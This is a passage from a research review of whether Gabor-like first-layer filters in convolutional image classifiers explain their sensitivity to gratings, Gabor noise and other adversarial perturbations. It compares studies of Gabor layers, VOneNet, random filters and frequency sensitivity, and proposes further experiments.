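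The result also provides a control missing from the Gabor noise experiments. A plain grating at a bound of 10 changed 38.7% of ResNet-50's labels, compared with 46.8% for typical Gabor noise at a bound of 12. Much of Gabor noise's effect may therefore come from its frequency and orientation rather than its irregularities. The comparison is rough because Tsuzuku and Sato trained their own networks and used the best of many gratings, whereas the Gabor patterns had random settings.

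The effect could be even larger on smaller images. At the same bound of 10, the most effective grating for each network changed 50.7% to 82.3% of labels on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% to 95.8% on CIFAR-100. Changing a single pixel by the full range had almost no effect on any dataset.

To test whether this sensitivity comes from the architecture, Tsuzuku and Sato repeated the search with a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. In most cases, it had no clearly sensitive frequencies and resisted gratings better than the convolutional networks. Both kinds of network learned from the same images, so the images alone can't explain the difference.

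The comparison covered only five collections of small images, not ImageNet. A fully connected network also differs from a convolutional one in several ways, including window size, weight sharing, depth and usually accuracy. A convolutional architecture alone is not enough to create the weakness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best grating changed fewer than 1% of labels in three of four convolutional networks, even with a bound of 30.

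### Sensitivity without Gabor-shaped filters

A grating has the same contrast across the whole image, with no Gaussian window. In the linear analysis, sensitivity to gratings follows from applying the same weights at every position, whatever the filters' shape. A checkerboard or random filter would also have a grating as its most disruptive input. Gratings keep their form under convolution. This fact applies here because it concerns inputs, although Hadji and Wildes couldn't derive the shape of the filters from it.

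*LOTOS* (2024) proves that all one-channel convolutional layers with wrap-around edges have the same set of gratings as their singular vectors, and only the order differs. The filter's weights determine which gratings have the strongest effect and how strong that effect is.

Gabor-like filters can still matter because they concentrate a layer's sensitivity at certain frequencies. The hypothesis of Co and colleagues could therefore explain why particular stripe widths disturb a network, even if the general sensitivity to stripes has another source. But the analysis predicts that gratings can disturb a trained network even without Gabor-shaped filters, so finding such a grating is not evidence that the network has them.

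Vulnerability to small perturbations in general doesn't depend on learned filters either. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial perturbations about 1/√d the size of the image, where d is the number of input values. For 224 by 224 colour images, this would be about 0.26%, up to a constant factor. A single step of gradient descent is enough to find them. However, these perturbations are specific to each image, and the result doesn't show that untrained networks share a universal pattern.

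### Do local convolutions favour fine patterns?

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, also trace adversarial perturbations to the convolutional architecture, but they emphasise fine patterns. Their argument has three steps:

1. Weight sharing creates an inductive bias towards features made of only a few frequencies. Earlier theory had shown this for linear networks whose filters are as wide as the image.
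2. A small window prevents a filter from having a narrow range of frequencies. Smaller filters therefore spread more of their sensitivity to high frequencies.
3. Adversarial perturbations reflect the features that the network has learned, so they contain more high frequencies too.

In one experiment, researchers trained different architectures on CIFAR-10 and computed a separate perturbation for each test image. Perturbations for networks with small shared filters had more power at high frequencies than those for fully connected networks. Locally connected networks, which don't share weights, showed much less of this increase, especially the deeper ones. The bias toward high frequencies therefore seems to require both small windows and shared weights. The architectures did not differ on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail.

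In another experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues added a faint pattern to each image that revealed its category, using only coarse, intermediate or fine frequencies. These linear networks classify roughly 40% of new images correctly without the pattern, and a network that can use it should do far better. The table shows the accuracy of networks with three hidden layers.

| Architecture | Coarse signal | Intermediate signal | Fine signal |
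|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Small windows, separate weights | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Shared filters as wide as the image | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |

The signals had different strengths, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Small shared filters made both the intermediate and fine signals usable, which suggests that they let the network use a broad range of frequencies rather than biasing it specifically towards the finest.

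The trade-off between position and frequency implies that a small filter must respond to a wide range of frequencies, but it need not respond most to high ones. For example, a 3 by 3 filter that averages its window passes the coarsest patterns best. The data and training must therefore determine where in that range the filter is most sensitive.

Perturbations for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 had more power at low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18 with similar accuracy. Removing weight sharing from the transformers' first layer shifted the power further towards low frequencies. This fits the theory, since that layer works like a convolution with a large stride.

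The architecture affects which perturbations work, but none of these changes made the networks safe. With a bound of 8, the image-specific attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every architecture, including the fully connected ones.

### Why the studies disagree about frequency

Tsuzuku and Sato found that ImageNet networks were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed a similar tendency. Tsuzuku and Sato call it a myth that adversarial perturbations tend to have high frequencies. This seems to contradict Ortega Caro and colleagues, though several differences reduce the conflict.

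The most important difference is that Tsuzuku and Sato's sensitivity maps show how many labels one fixed grating changes, whereas Ortega Caro and colleagues analysed patterns tailored to each image. A tailored pattern can place fine details exactly where a particular image is vulnerable, but a universal pattern has to work on images whose details lie in different places. This only partly explains the conflict, because Tsuzuku and Sato also examined some image-specific perturbations on small images and found them concentrated at the same frequencies to which the networks were sensitive.

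The claims also use different comparisons. Ortega Caro and colleagues say that small shared filters lead to more high-frequency power than other architectures do, but they explicitly don't claim that all adversarial perturbations have high frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that perturbations for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had power spread evenly over all frequencies. Such perturbations have a larger share of their power at high frequencies than photographs do, because coarse patterns dominate photographs, but not a larger share than random noise.

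Yin and colleagues also tested single gratings and found normally trained networks sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. But their ImageNet map covers only gratings with up to 31 cycles across the image in each direction, so its finest horizontal or vertical stripes repeat about every 7 pixels. The map leaves out most of the range where Tsuzuku and Sato found networks to be robust. The gratings Yin and colleagues used were also about two and a half times as strong as those that produced the 34.6% to 49.7% fooling rates.

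*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. CIFAR-10 images, for example, are only 32 pixels wide, so the outline of an object can contain frequencies that would count as fine detail in a larger photograph. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that perturbations for normally trained networks have less high-frequency power on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, with a strong contribution from intermediate frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that training on noisy or adversarial images made networks more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the lowest ones.

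The intermediate peak on ImageNet agrees with the energy profile of trained first layers, which are also most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. The first layer could be determining which frequencies the whole network is most vulnerable to. But later layers could prefer the same frequencies for the same reasons, and an attacker isn't limited to the peak. In tests on models that process both images and text, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that image-specific attacks worked whether they used only low or only high frequencies.

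## Are the first-layer filters the cause of the vulnerability?

If Gabor-like filters cause the sensitivity to Gabor noise, a network with a different first layer should have a different sensitivity, even if it classifies ordinary photographs about equally well. For example, a network without filters for fine vertical stripes should be less sensitive to those stripes, but not much less sensitive to coarse or horizontal ones.

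Random filters respond much less strongly to gratings than Gabor filters do, as the earlier calculation showed. A network with random first-layer filters should therefore lose much of its extra sensitivity to stripes, unless later layers combine those filters into striped ones.

Attacks tailored to each image are a poorer test of the claim, because they can produce a pattern that matches a filter of any shape. Yet most experiments that change the first layer use such attacks.

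### Gabor layers

In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019), Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues replaced up to three early layers of several networks with "Gabor layers", whose filters must follow the Gabor formula. Training adjusts the frequency, the phase, and the width and elongation of the window, but not the individual weights. Each set of these values defines eight filters with fixed orientations and separately learned strengths. The layer applies every filter to each colour channel separately, replaces negative responses with zero and mixes the results with a 1 by 1 convolution.

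They tested the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack builds a separate pattern for each image by taking many small steps in the direction that increases the network's error, trimming the pattern back to the bound after each step. The table shows the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly, with a bound of 8 for the attack.

| Network and images | Standard, no attack | Gabor, no attack | Standard, attacked | Gabor, attacked |
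|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 23.6 | 30.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 67.5 | 64.5 | 18.5 | 25.8 |
| VGG16, house numbers | 96.5 | 96.2 | 5.8 | 14.6 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.5 | 45.2 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.7 | 76.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

These results are evidence against the simple claim that Gabor-shaped filters are the weakness, since networks with only such filters in their early layers did better under attack. However, the largest gains were in VGG16, where Pérez and colleagues replaced three layers. Their supplementary results for CIFAR-100 show what each replacement added.

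| Layers replaced in VGG16 | No attack | Bound of 2 | Bound of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 27.2 | 18.5 |
| First | 67.1 | 27.3 | 20.1 |
| First two | 64.1 | 31.4 | 26.1 |
| First three | 64.5 | 31.1 | 25.8 |

Replacing only the first layer added 1.6 percentage points at a bound of 8 and almost nothing at a bound of 2. Most of the improvement, and most of the loss in ordinary accuracy, came from replacing the second layer.

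The number of filters mattered too. With only the first layer replaced, accuracy under attack was 23.1% with one family of Gabor filters and 19.0% with six. A single family has only one frequency and one window shape, so it passes on less information about the image. This restriction, rather than the Gabor shape, could make the network harder to attack. A control with equally few unrestricted filters would help separate the two explanations.

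Pérez and colleagues compared family sizes on test images, so the reported gains may be somewhat optimistic. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, two families raised accuracy under one attack from 4.4% to 7.9%, but three lowered it to 2.2%.

### What the penalty does to the filters

Pérez and colleagues also trained versions with a penalty that limits the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. For one convolutional filter with wrap-around edges, this constant is the largest factor by which the filter magnifies any grating, which is 8 for the vertical-edge filter. For a Gabor filter, they derived an upper limit on the constant. This limit falls as the window narrows, so the penalty favours narrow windows.

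In the extreme case, the window shrinks to one pixel and the filter copies the image. It multiplies every grating by the same factor, so it has no preferred frequency or orientation. All the LeNet filters took this form when trained with the penalty, and accuracy under the same attack rose from 7.9% to 22.7%. Some filters were already close to single points without the penalty.

The greatest relative improvement in these experiments therefore came from filters that were no longer striped. This supports the causal claim more than the paper's title suggests, but handwritten digits are a special case because they are almost entirely black and white, so a network can remove much of a faint pattern by ignoring small brightness values. In AlexNet, the penalty hardly changed the filters' shapes and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points.

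A small factor in the first layer doesn't guarantee a robust network. Dividing all the weights of the vertical-edge filter by 8 would reduce its largest factor to 1, but the next layer could undo this by multiplying the filter's output by 8. The limit derived for the Gabor filter also leaves out the learned strengths and the 1 by 1 convolution, both of which can restore the original sensitivity.

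### Was the attack strong enough?

Some of Pérez and colleagues' results suggest that the attack missed perturbations that would have worked. Standard AlexNet classified 4.8% of images correctly with a perturbation bound of 8 but 5.4% with a bound of 16. The larger bound allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a perfect attack could never do worse with it. The undefended VGG16's accuracy of 23.6% on CIFAR-10 under attack is also surprisingly high. Gabor layers may have made the networks harder for this attack to search as well as less sensitive to perturbations.

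Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, gives a better comparison because the network has already had to withstand strong attacks. Gabor layers with the penalty raised VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.0% to 44.0% with adversarial training, and from 23.6% to 30.7% without it.

On ImageNet, where filters and images are closer to those in the Gabor noise experiments, the benefit disappeared. VGG16's accuracy under attack with a bound of 8 was 3.0% with standard layers and 2.2% with Gabor layers. The fooling rate fell slightly, from 95.1% to 94.5%, but accuracy without an attack also fell, from 71.2% to 68.9%. Pérez and colleagues started the Gabor version from already trained weights to save computing time, so the two networks also had different training histories.

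These experiments have a more basic problem as a test of the causal claim. AlexNet's standard first layer already contains many Gabor-like filters, so a Gabor layer makes them more regular instead of introducing them. Testing whether these striped filters are harmful requires comparing them with filters that aren't striped. The Gabor layer also removes filters that compare colours directly, because each Gabor filter receives only one channel.

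### A simulated visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, compared how well 30 networks trained on ImageNet could predict the responses of 102 cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys to 450 images. Networks that predicted the responses better were also more accurate under very faint attacks, with a correlation of 0.85 (0.73 excluding three adversarially trained networks). The comparison gives no sign that a more cortex-like network is more fragile, although it measures responses and not filter shapes.

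They then built VOneNet, a network whose first stage is a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. The stage has three parts:

- Gabor filters with orientations, frequencies and sizes drawn at random from distributions measured in animals. Each filter acts on a single colour channel.
- Two kinds of non-linear unit, 256 of each. "Simple" units replace negative responses with zero. "Complex" units combine two filters whose stripes differ by a quarter of a cycle, so their response depends little on the exact position of the stripes.
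- Random noise added to every unit, with a variance equal to the unit's response.

Training changes only the later layers, including a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels.

The noise has a standard deviation of 2 when the response is 4, and of 10 when the response is 100. An extra 5 added to a response of 100 is therefore hard to detect. Later layers have to learn to recognise objects despite such fluctuations, and learning this could also make them ignore small changes from an added pattern.

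Dapello and colleagues put this stage in front of ResNet-50, AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system. All three became more robust to attacks that had access to their weights, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The improvement over the original networks was 18% on a score that combined attacks with natural distortions such as blur and noise.

In their tests with parts of the stage removed, the noise accounted for much of the gain in robustness to attacks. But noise without the cortex-like features helped less, and the two together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Much of the robustness remained when they trained the network with noise but switched it off during the attack. The later layers had therefore learned something that made them more robust, although the Gabor filters had not changed.

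Dapello and colleagues used attacks much fainter than Co and colleagues' Gabor noise, with bounds of 0.25 and 1 instead of 12. They chose such small bounds because stronger attacks leave ordinary networks with almost no correct answers, which makes the networks impossible to compare.

### Fixed Gabor filters against fixed random filters

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the VOneNet experiment on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8, using a small convolutional network for the later layers. They also replaced the Gabor filters with fixed random ones, which comes closest to the comparison needed to test the causal claim. The table gives accuracy without an attack, under PGD, and under AutoAttack, a collection of attacks designed to test defences more thoroughly.

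| Fixed filters | Noise | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random | None | 68.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gabor | Modelled on neurons | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Random | Modelled on neurons | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Gabor | Constant size | 63.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Random | Constant size | 64.5% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Without noise, neither Gabor nor random filters gave any real protection. The bound was so large that both networks failed almost completely, so a small difference between them would not be visible. With neuron-like noise, Gabor filters did better than random ones, but this advantage almost disappeared when the noise had a constant size. Edges may produce strong, distinct responses in Gabor filters that survive the neuron-like noise, while random filters spread the same information over many weaker responses.

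Most of the noisy networks were more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is meant to be the harder test. Noise makes an attack's directions unreliable, so the lower of the two figures is the safer estimate. On that estimate, even the best network in the table was only as accurate as guessing (10% for ten categories). An adversarially trained network of similar size had 31.5% accuracy under PGD and 26.2% under AutoAttack.

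Su and Kempe obtained better results with the scattering transform, a fixed sequence of wavelet filters at several scales. Wavelets are small waves confined to part of the image, and those that detect orientation closely resemble Gabor functions. With constant-size noise, one version classified only 50.8% of unaltered images correctly, but it still classified 24.0% correctly under PGD and 41.4% under AutoAttack. Without noise, it classified 76.4% of unaltered images correctly but almost none under attack. Localised, oriented filters can therefore be part of a robust network or a fragile one, depending on what else the network contains.

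This comparison is strong evidence that Gabor filters alone don't make a network robust. It also doesn't suggest that they make a network unusually fragile, since the random filters were no safer. But all the attacks were tailored to individual images. A network with random filters could fail under such an attack and still resist Gabor noise better than a network with Gabor filters.

### Later front ends

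Two successors to VOneNet removed the noise and used Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are 64 pixels wide. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compares Gabor filters whose settings follow measurements of animal cells with filters whose settings are spread evenly, and concludes that greater robustness requires the biological match. If so, the presence of Gabor filters matters less than which orientations, frequencies and sizes they cover.

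*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of visual processing before the cortex. The version of VOneNet it uses for comparison has filters with stripes that repeat about every 3 pixels at the finest and about every 64 at the coarsest. This range includes the stripe widths that disturbed networks in the Gabor noise experiments, so testing these networks with such noise would be informative.

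A front end can also raise measured robustness without Gabor-like filters. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a fixed smoothing filter modelled on electrical connections between cells in the retina. Under a PGD attack, ResNet-50 with this filter classified 47.5% of images correctly and VGG19 classified 68.4%, compared with about 10% for simpler ways of cleaning the image, such as JPEG compression. The benefit disappeared when the training gradients could pass through the filter, which Yue and colleagues attribute to attacks that exploit the same gradients. Part of the measured robustness may therefore reflect how hard the network was to attack using gradients. A test with Gabor noise would avoid this problem because the noise is generated without gradients.

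Fixed Gabor filters can also change a network's accuracy on ordinary images, which complicates any comparison at equal accuracy. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, trained networks on photographs of ten objects taken from one distance and tested them on photographs taken from other distances. Preprocessing with Gabor filters of two sizes raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 61.9% to 68.6% and ResNet-18's from 92.1% to 94.4%. Filters of only one size and phase lowered ResNet-18's average accuracy to 88.2%. They did not test attacks or added noise.

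### Early layers and the course of training

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, used natural distortions rather than attacks to study how a network's robustness changes during training. At several stages, they compared each layer's output for clean and distorted copies of the same images. In the early layers, the two outputs were most similar early in training and became less similar as it continued.

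Yang and colleagues then tried two ways to preserve the early state. One stops updating the early layers after a few passes through the training images, while the later layers keep learning. The other resets the early layers to their weights from an earlier point and then lets them change only slowly. Both methods improved ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of distorted photographs. The researchers also compared them with the two Gabor designs.

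| ResNet-50 version | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% |
| Gabor layers | 37.5% |
| VOneNet | 40.3% |
| Early layers frozen | 42.5% |
| Early layers reset | 43.1% |

Gabor layers lowered accuracy here and VOneNet raised it only slightly, so the effect of Gabor filters depends on both the test and the rest of the design.

The freezing results seem to support the causal claim, since learned early layers appear to make the network more fragile, but the timing fits less well. Yang and colleagues froze the early layers after between 0 and 40 passes through ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Freezing later reduced robustness only marginally, and every version did better than the standard network. Freezing at 0 presumably leaves the early layers with their random starting weights, so the benefit doesn't require any useful structure to emerge first.

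Ricci and colleagues' measurements suggest that the filters form between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, which would be roughly passes 2 to 20 through ImageNet-100 with batches of 256 images. If the appearance of Gabor-like filters were the main source of fragility, robustness should drop sharply over this period. Yang and colleagues found a gradual decline, which suggests that it is not the main source, although their networks may form filters at a different rate.

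Another of their results fits the causal claim better. Freezing or resetting the early layers reduced the errors caused by perturbations at intermediate and high frequencies. The early layers can therefore influence which frequencies disturb a network. But these layers include more than the first one, and the later layers had been trained with them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the first-layer filters.

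### The frequency content of the training images

A network may be sensitive to intermediate frequencies because they help it recognise the objects in its training images. If so, any first layer that passes these frequencies would leave the network vulnerable, whatever its filters look like. Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because adding noise to the training images changed which frequencies a network was sensitive to while its architecture stayed the same.

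The training images also shape the filters, as Chowers and Weiss showed by altering one principal component of the image patches. The images could therefore affect a network's sensitivity through its first layer, and both explanations would then be partly right. Researchers could separate the two by giving several networks identical frozen first-layer filters and training them on images with different frequency content. If different frequencies then disturb the networks, the images must be acting through the later layers. If the sensitivity stays the same across the networks but changes when researchers swap the frozen filters, the first layer is the better explanation.

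*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports a related experiment with AlexNet. Training on blurred images changes which frequencies a network can use, and the researchers expected VOneNet's wide range of Gabor filters to make this effect more human-like. Replacing AlexNet's first layer with the VOneNet stage made no significant difference to how well the network recognised images with the fine detail removed or images containing only a limited band of frequencies. This suggests that the training images and later layers can matter more than the first-layer filters, but recognising a filtered image is a different task from resisting an added pattern.

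### Vulnerability in later layers

The first layer could also pass on a harmless disturbance that later layers amplify. Yang and colleagues found that a network can become more robust with little change in its early layers. They trained linear classifiers on the outputs of different layers in ResNet-50 and compared their accuracy on clean and distorted images. Three established training methods, including one that blends pairs of images, narrowed the gap between clean and distorted accuracy in layers 40 and 49 but left it nearly the same as in the standard network in layers 1 and 10.

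The other interventions also suggest that the later layers matter. In VGG16, replacing the second layer helped more than replacing the first. VOneNet kept much of its robustness when the noise was removed after training, because its later layers had learned to cope with it. These results don't rule out a contribution from the first layer, since the later layers can only amplify what it passes on.

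Swapping the first layers of two networks, much as Yosinski and colleagues did to study transfer, would test where the vulnerability lies. The networks would have the same architecture, but one would be sensitive to Gabor noise and the other resistant. If the first-layer filters are the main cause, the sensitivity should move with them after the swap and as little retraining as possible, rather than stay with the later layers.

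A more precise test would keep the weights fixed and change only the first-layer filters' outputs. It would record each filter's output on a clean photograph, then run the network on the same photograph with Gabor noise added, replacing the outputs of the filters that best match the noise with the recorded ones. If this restores the original label much more often than replacing the outputs of the same number of other filters, the disturbance passes mainly through the matching filters. Replacing every filter's output would be uninformative, because the later layers would receive the same input as they did for the clean photograph.

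The control has to account for the size of the disturbance. Matching filters respond more strongly to the noise by definition, so restoring their outputs removes more of the total change. One could add an equally large change to the other filters' outputs and check whether it alters as many labels.

### Class-related content

Some universal perturbations may work because they contain traces of the objects the network has learned to recognise. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) computed patterns that push many images towards one chosen label. They mainly used ResNet-18 and ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad categories.

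When magnified, these universal patterns showed recognisable parts of the target category, such as the heads of birds and dogs or the outlines of cars, whereas perturbations tailored to a single image did not. To find out whether the recognisable parts mattered, Park and colleagues cut 64 patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a pattern at random positions and tested each one separately. The patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target.

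The universal patterns still worked to some extent after a shift in any direction, whereas tailored patterns fell to chance level (10%) when shifted by more than eight pixels. Stripes would also tolerate a shift, because they repeat, so this tolerance is compatible with both the first-layer account and the account based on class-related content.

Another experiment measured how much useful information about the categories the patterns contain:

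1. Choose a new label for each training image at random.
2. Add a pattern that pushes the image towards this label.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels.
4. Test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The new labels are unrelated to the original objects, so the network can learn about the real categories only from the added patterns. It reached 74.5% accuracy with tailored patterns and 23.2% with universal ones. Universal patterns therefore contain some information that helps classify real objects, but much less than tailored patterns, even though the universal ones look more meaningful to people.

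Park and colleagues also found that universal patterns transferred less well than tailored ones to a second ResNet-18 and to VGG16. If universal patterns worked mainly through first-layer filters that all networks share, we would expect them to transfer especially well. But they counted a transfer as successful only if the second network gave the chosen label, so a pattern could disturb many networks through their edge filters and still count as a failure because it produced a different wrong label in each.

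Class-related content cannot easily explain why Gabor noise works, because the noise contains no information about categories and the wrong labels it causes are usually spread over many of them. Exceptions such as the "window screen" pattern do fit this explanation. Computed universal perturbations and Gabor noise may therefore work for partly different reasons, even though they look similar.

Scrambling the phases of a computed pattern would help to show which explanation applies to it. Scrambling keeps the strength of every grating but destroys any bird's head or car outline. One could adjust the scrambled pattern to the same bound and compare its fooling rate with the original's. If the rate stays high, the pattern's frequencies and orientations are probably responsible. A large drop would show that the arrangement of the gratings matters. Because simple edges also depend on the phases,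 further tests could compare them with recognisable shapes.

### Testing the filters with Gabor noise

Tests of the interventions above mostly measure robustness to tailored attacks or natural distortions. Robustness to one disturbance does not necessarily extend to another, as Co and colleagues showed by comparing pixel noise and Gabor noise.

A direct test would train otherwise identical networks with three kinds of first layer: learned filters, frozen random filters and fixed Gabor filters. Several details would affect whether the results are interpretable:

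- The filters should be at least 7 by 7 pixels, because later layers can easily rebuild striped filters from small random ones.
- All versions should have the same number of filters and the same non-linear steps, without added noise or special penalties.
- The networks should be about equally accurate on clean photographs, if necessary by comparing them at different points in training.
- The test patterns should include plain gratings, soft blotches and pixel noise as well as Gabor noise, all with the same maximum change and, as far as possible, the same total power.

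With fixed Gabor filters, a more selective test could also compare a network that has no filters near a particular frequency and orientation with one that has the full set. If only the network without those filters resists stripes of that frequency and orientation, that would strongly support the first-layer account. If both networks are equally sensitive, other filters or later layers must be able to transmit the disturbance.

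Training on Gabor noise could show whether Gabor-like filters inevitably make a network vulnerable. Kang and colleagues tested networks on Gabor noise adjusted to each image, and those trained against that noise did far better than ordinary ones. We can't tell from the scores whether the first-layer filters changed or the later layers learned to ignore their responses.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by freezing an ordinary network's Gabor-like filters and training only the later layers on Gabor noise. If the network became resistant to the noise while keeping its accuracy on clean photographs, Gabor-like filters would not be enough to cause the vulnerability. If it became resistant only when the first layer was also trained, the next step would be to check which filters had changed and whether they had become less sensitive to the stripes in the noise.
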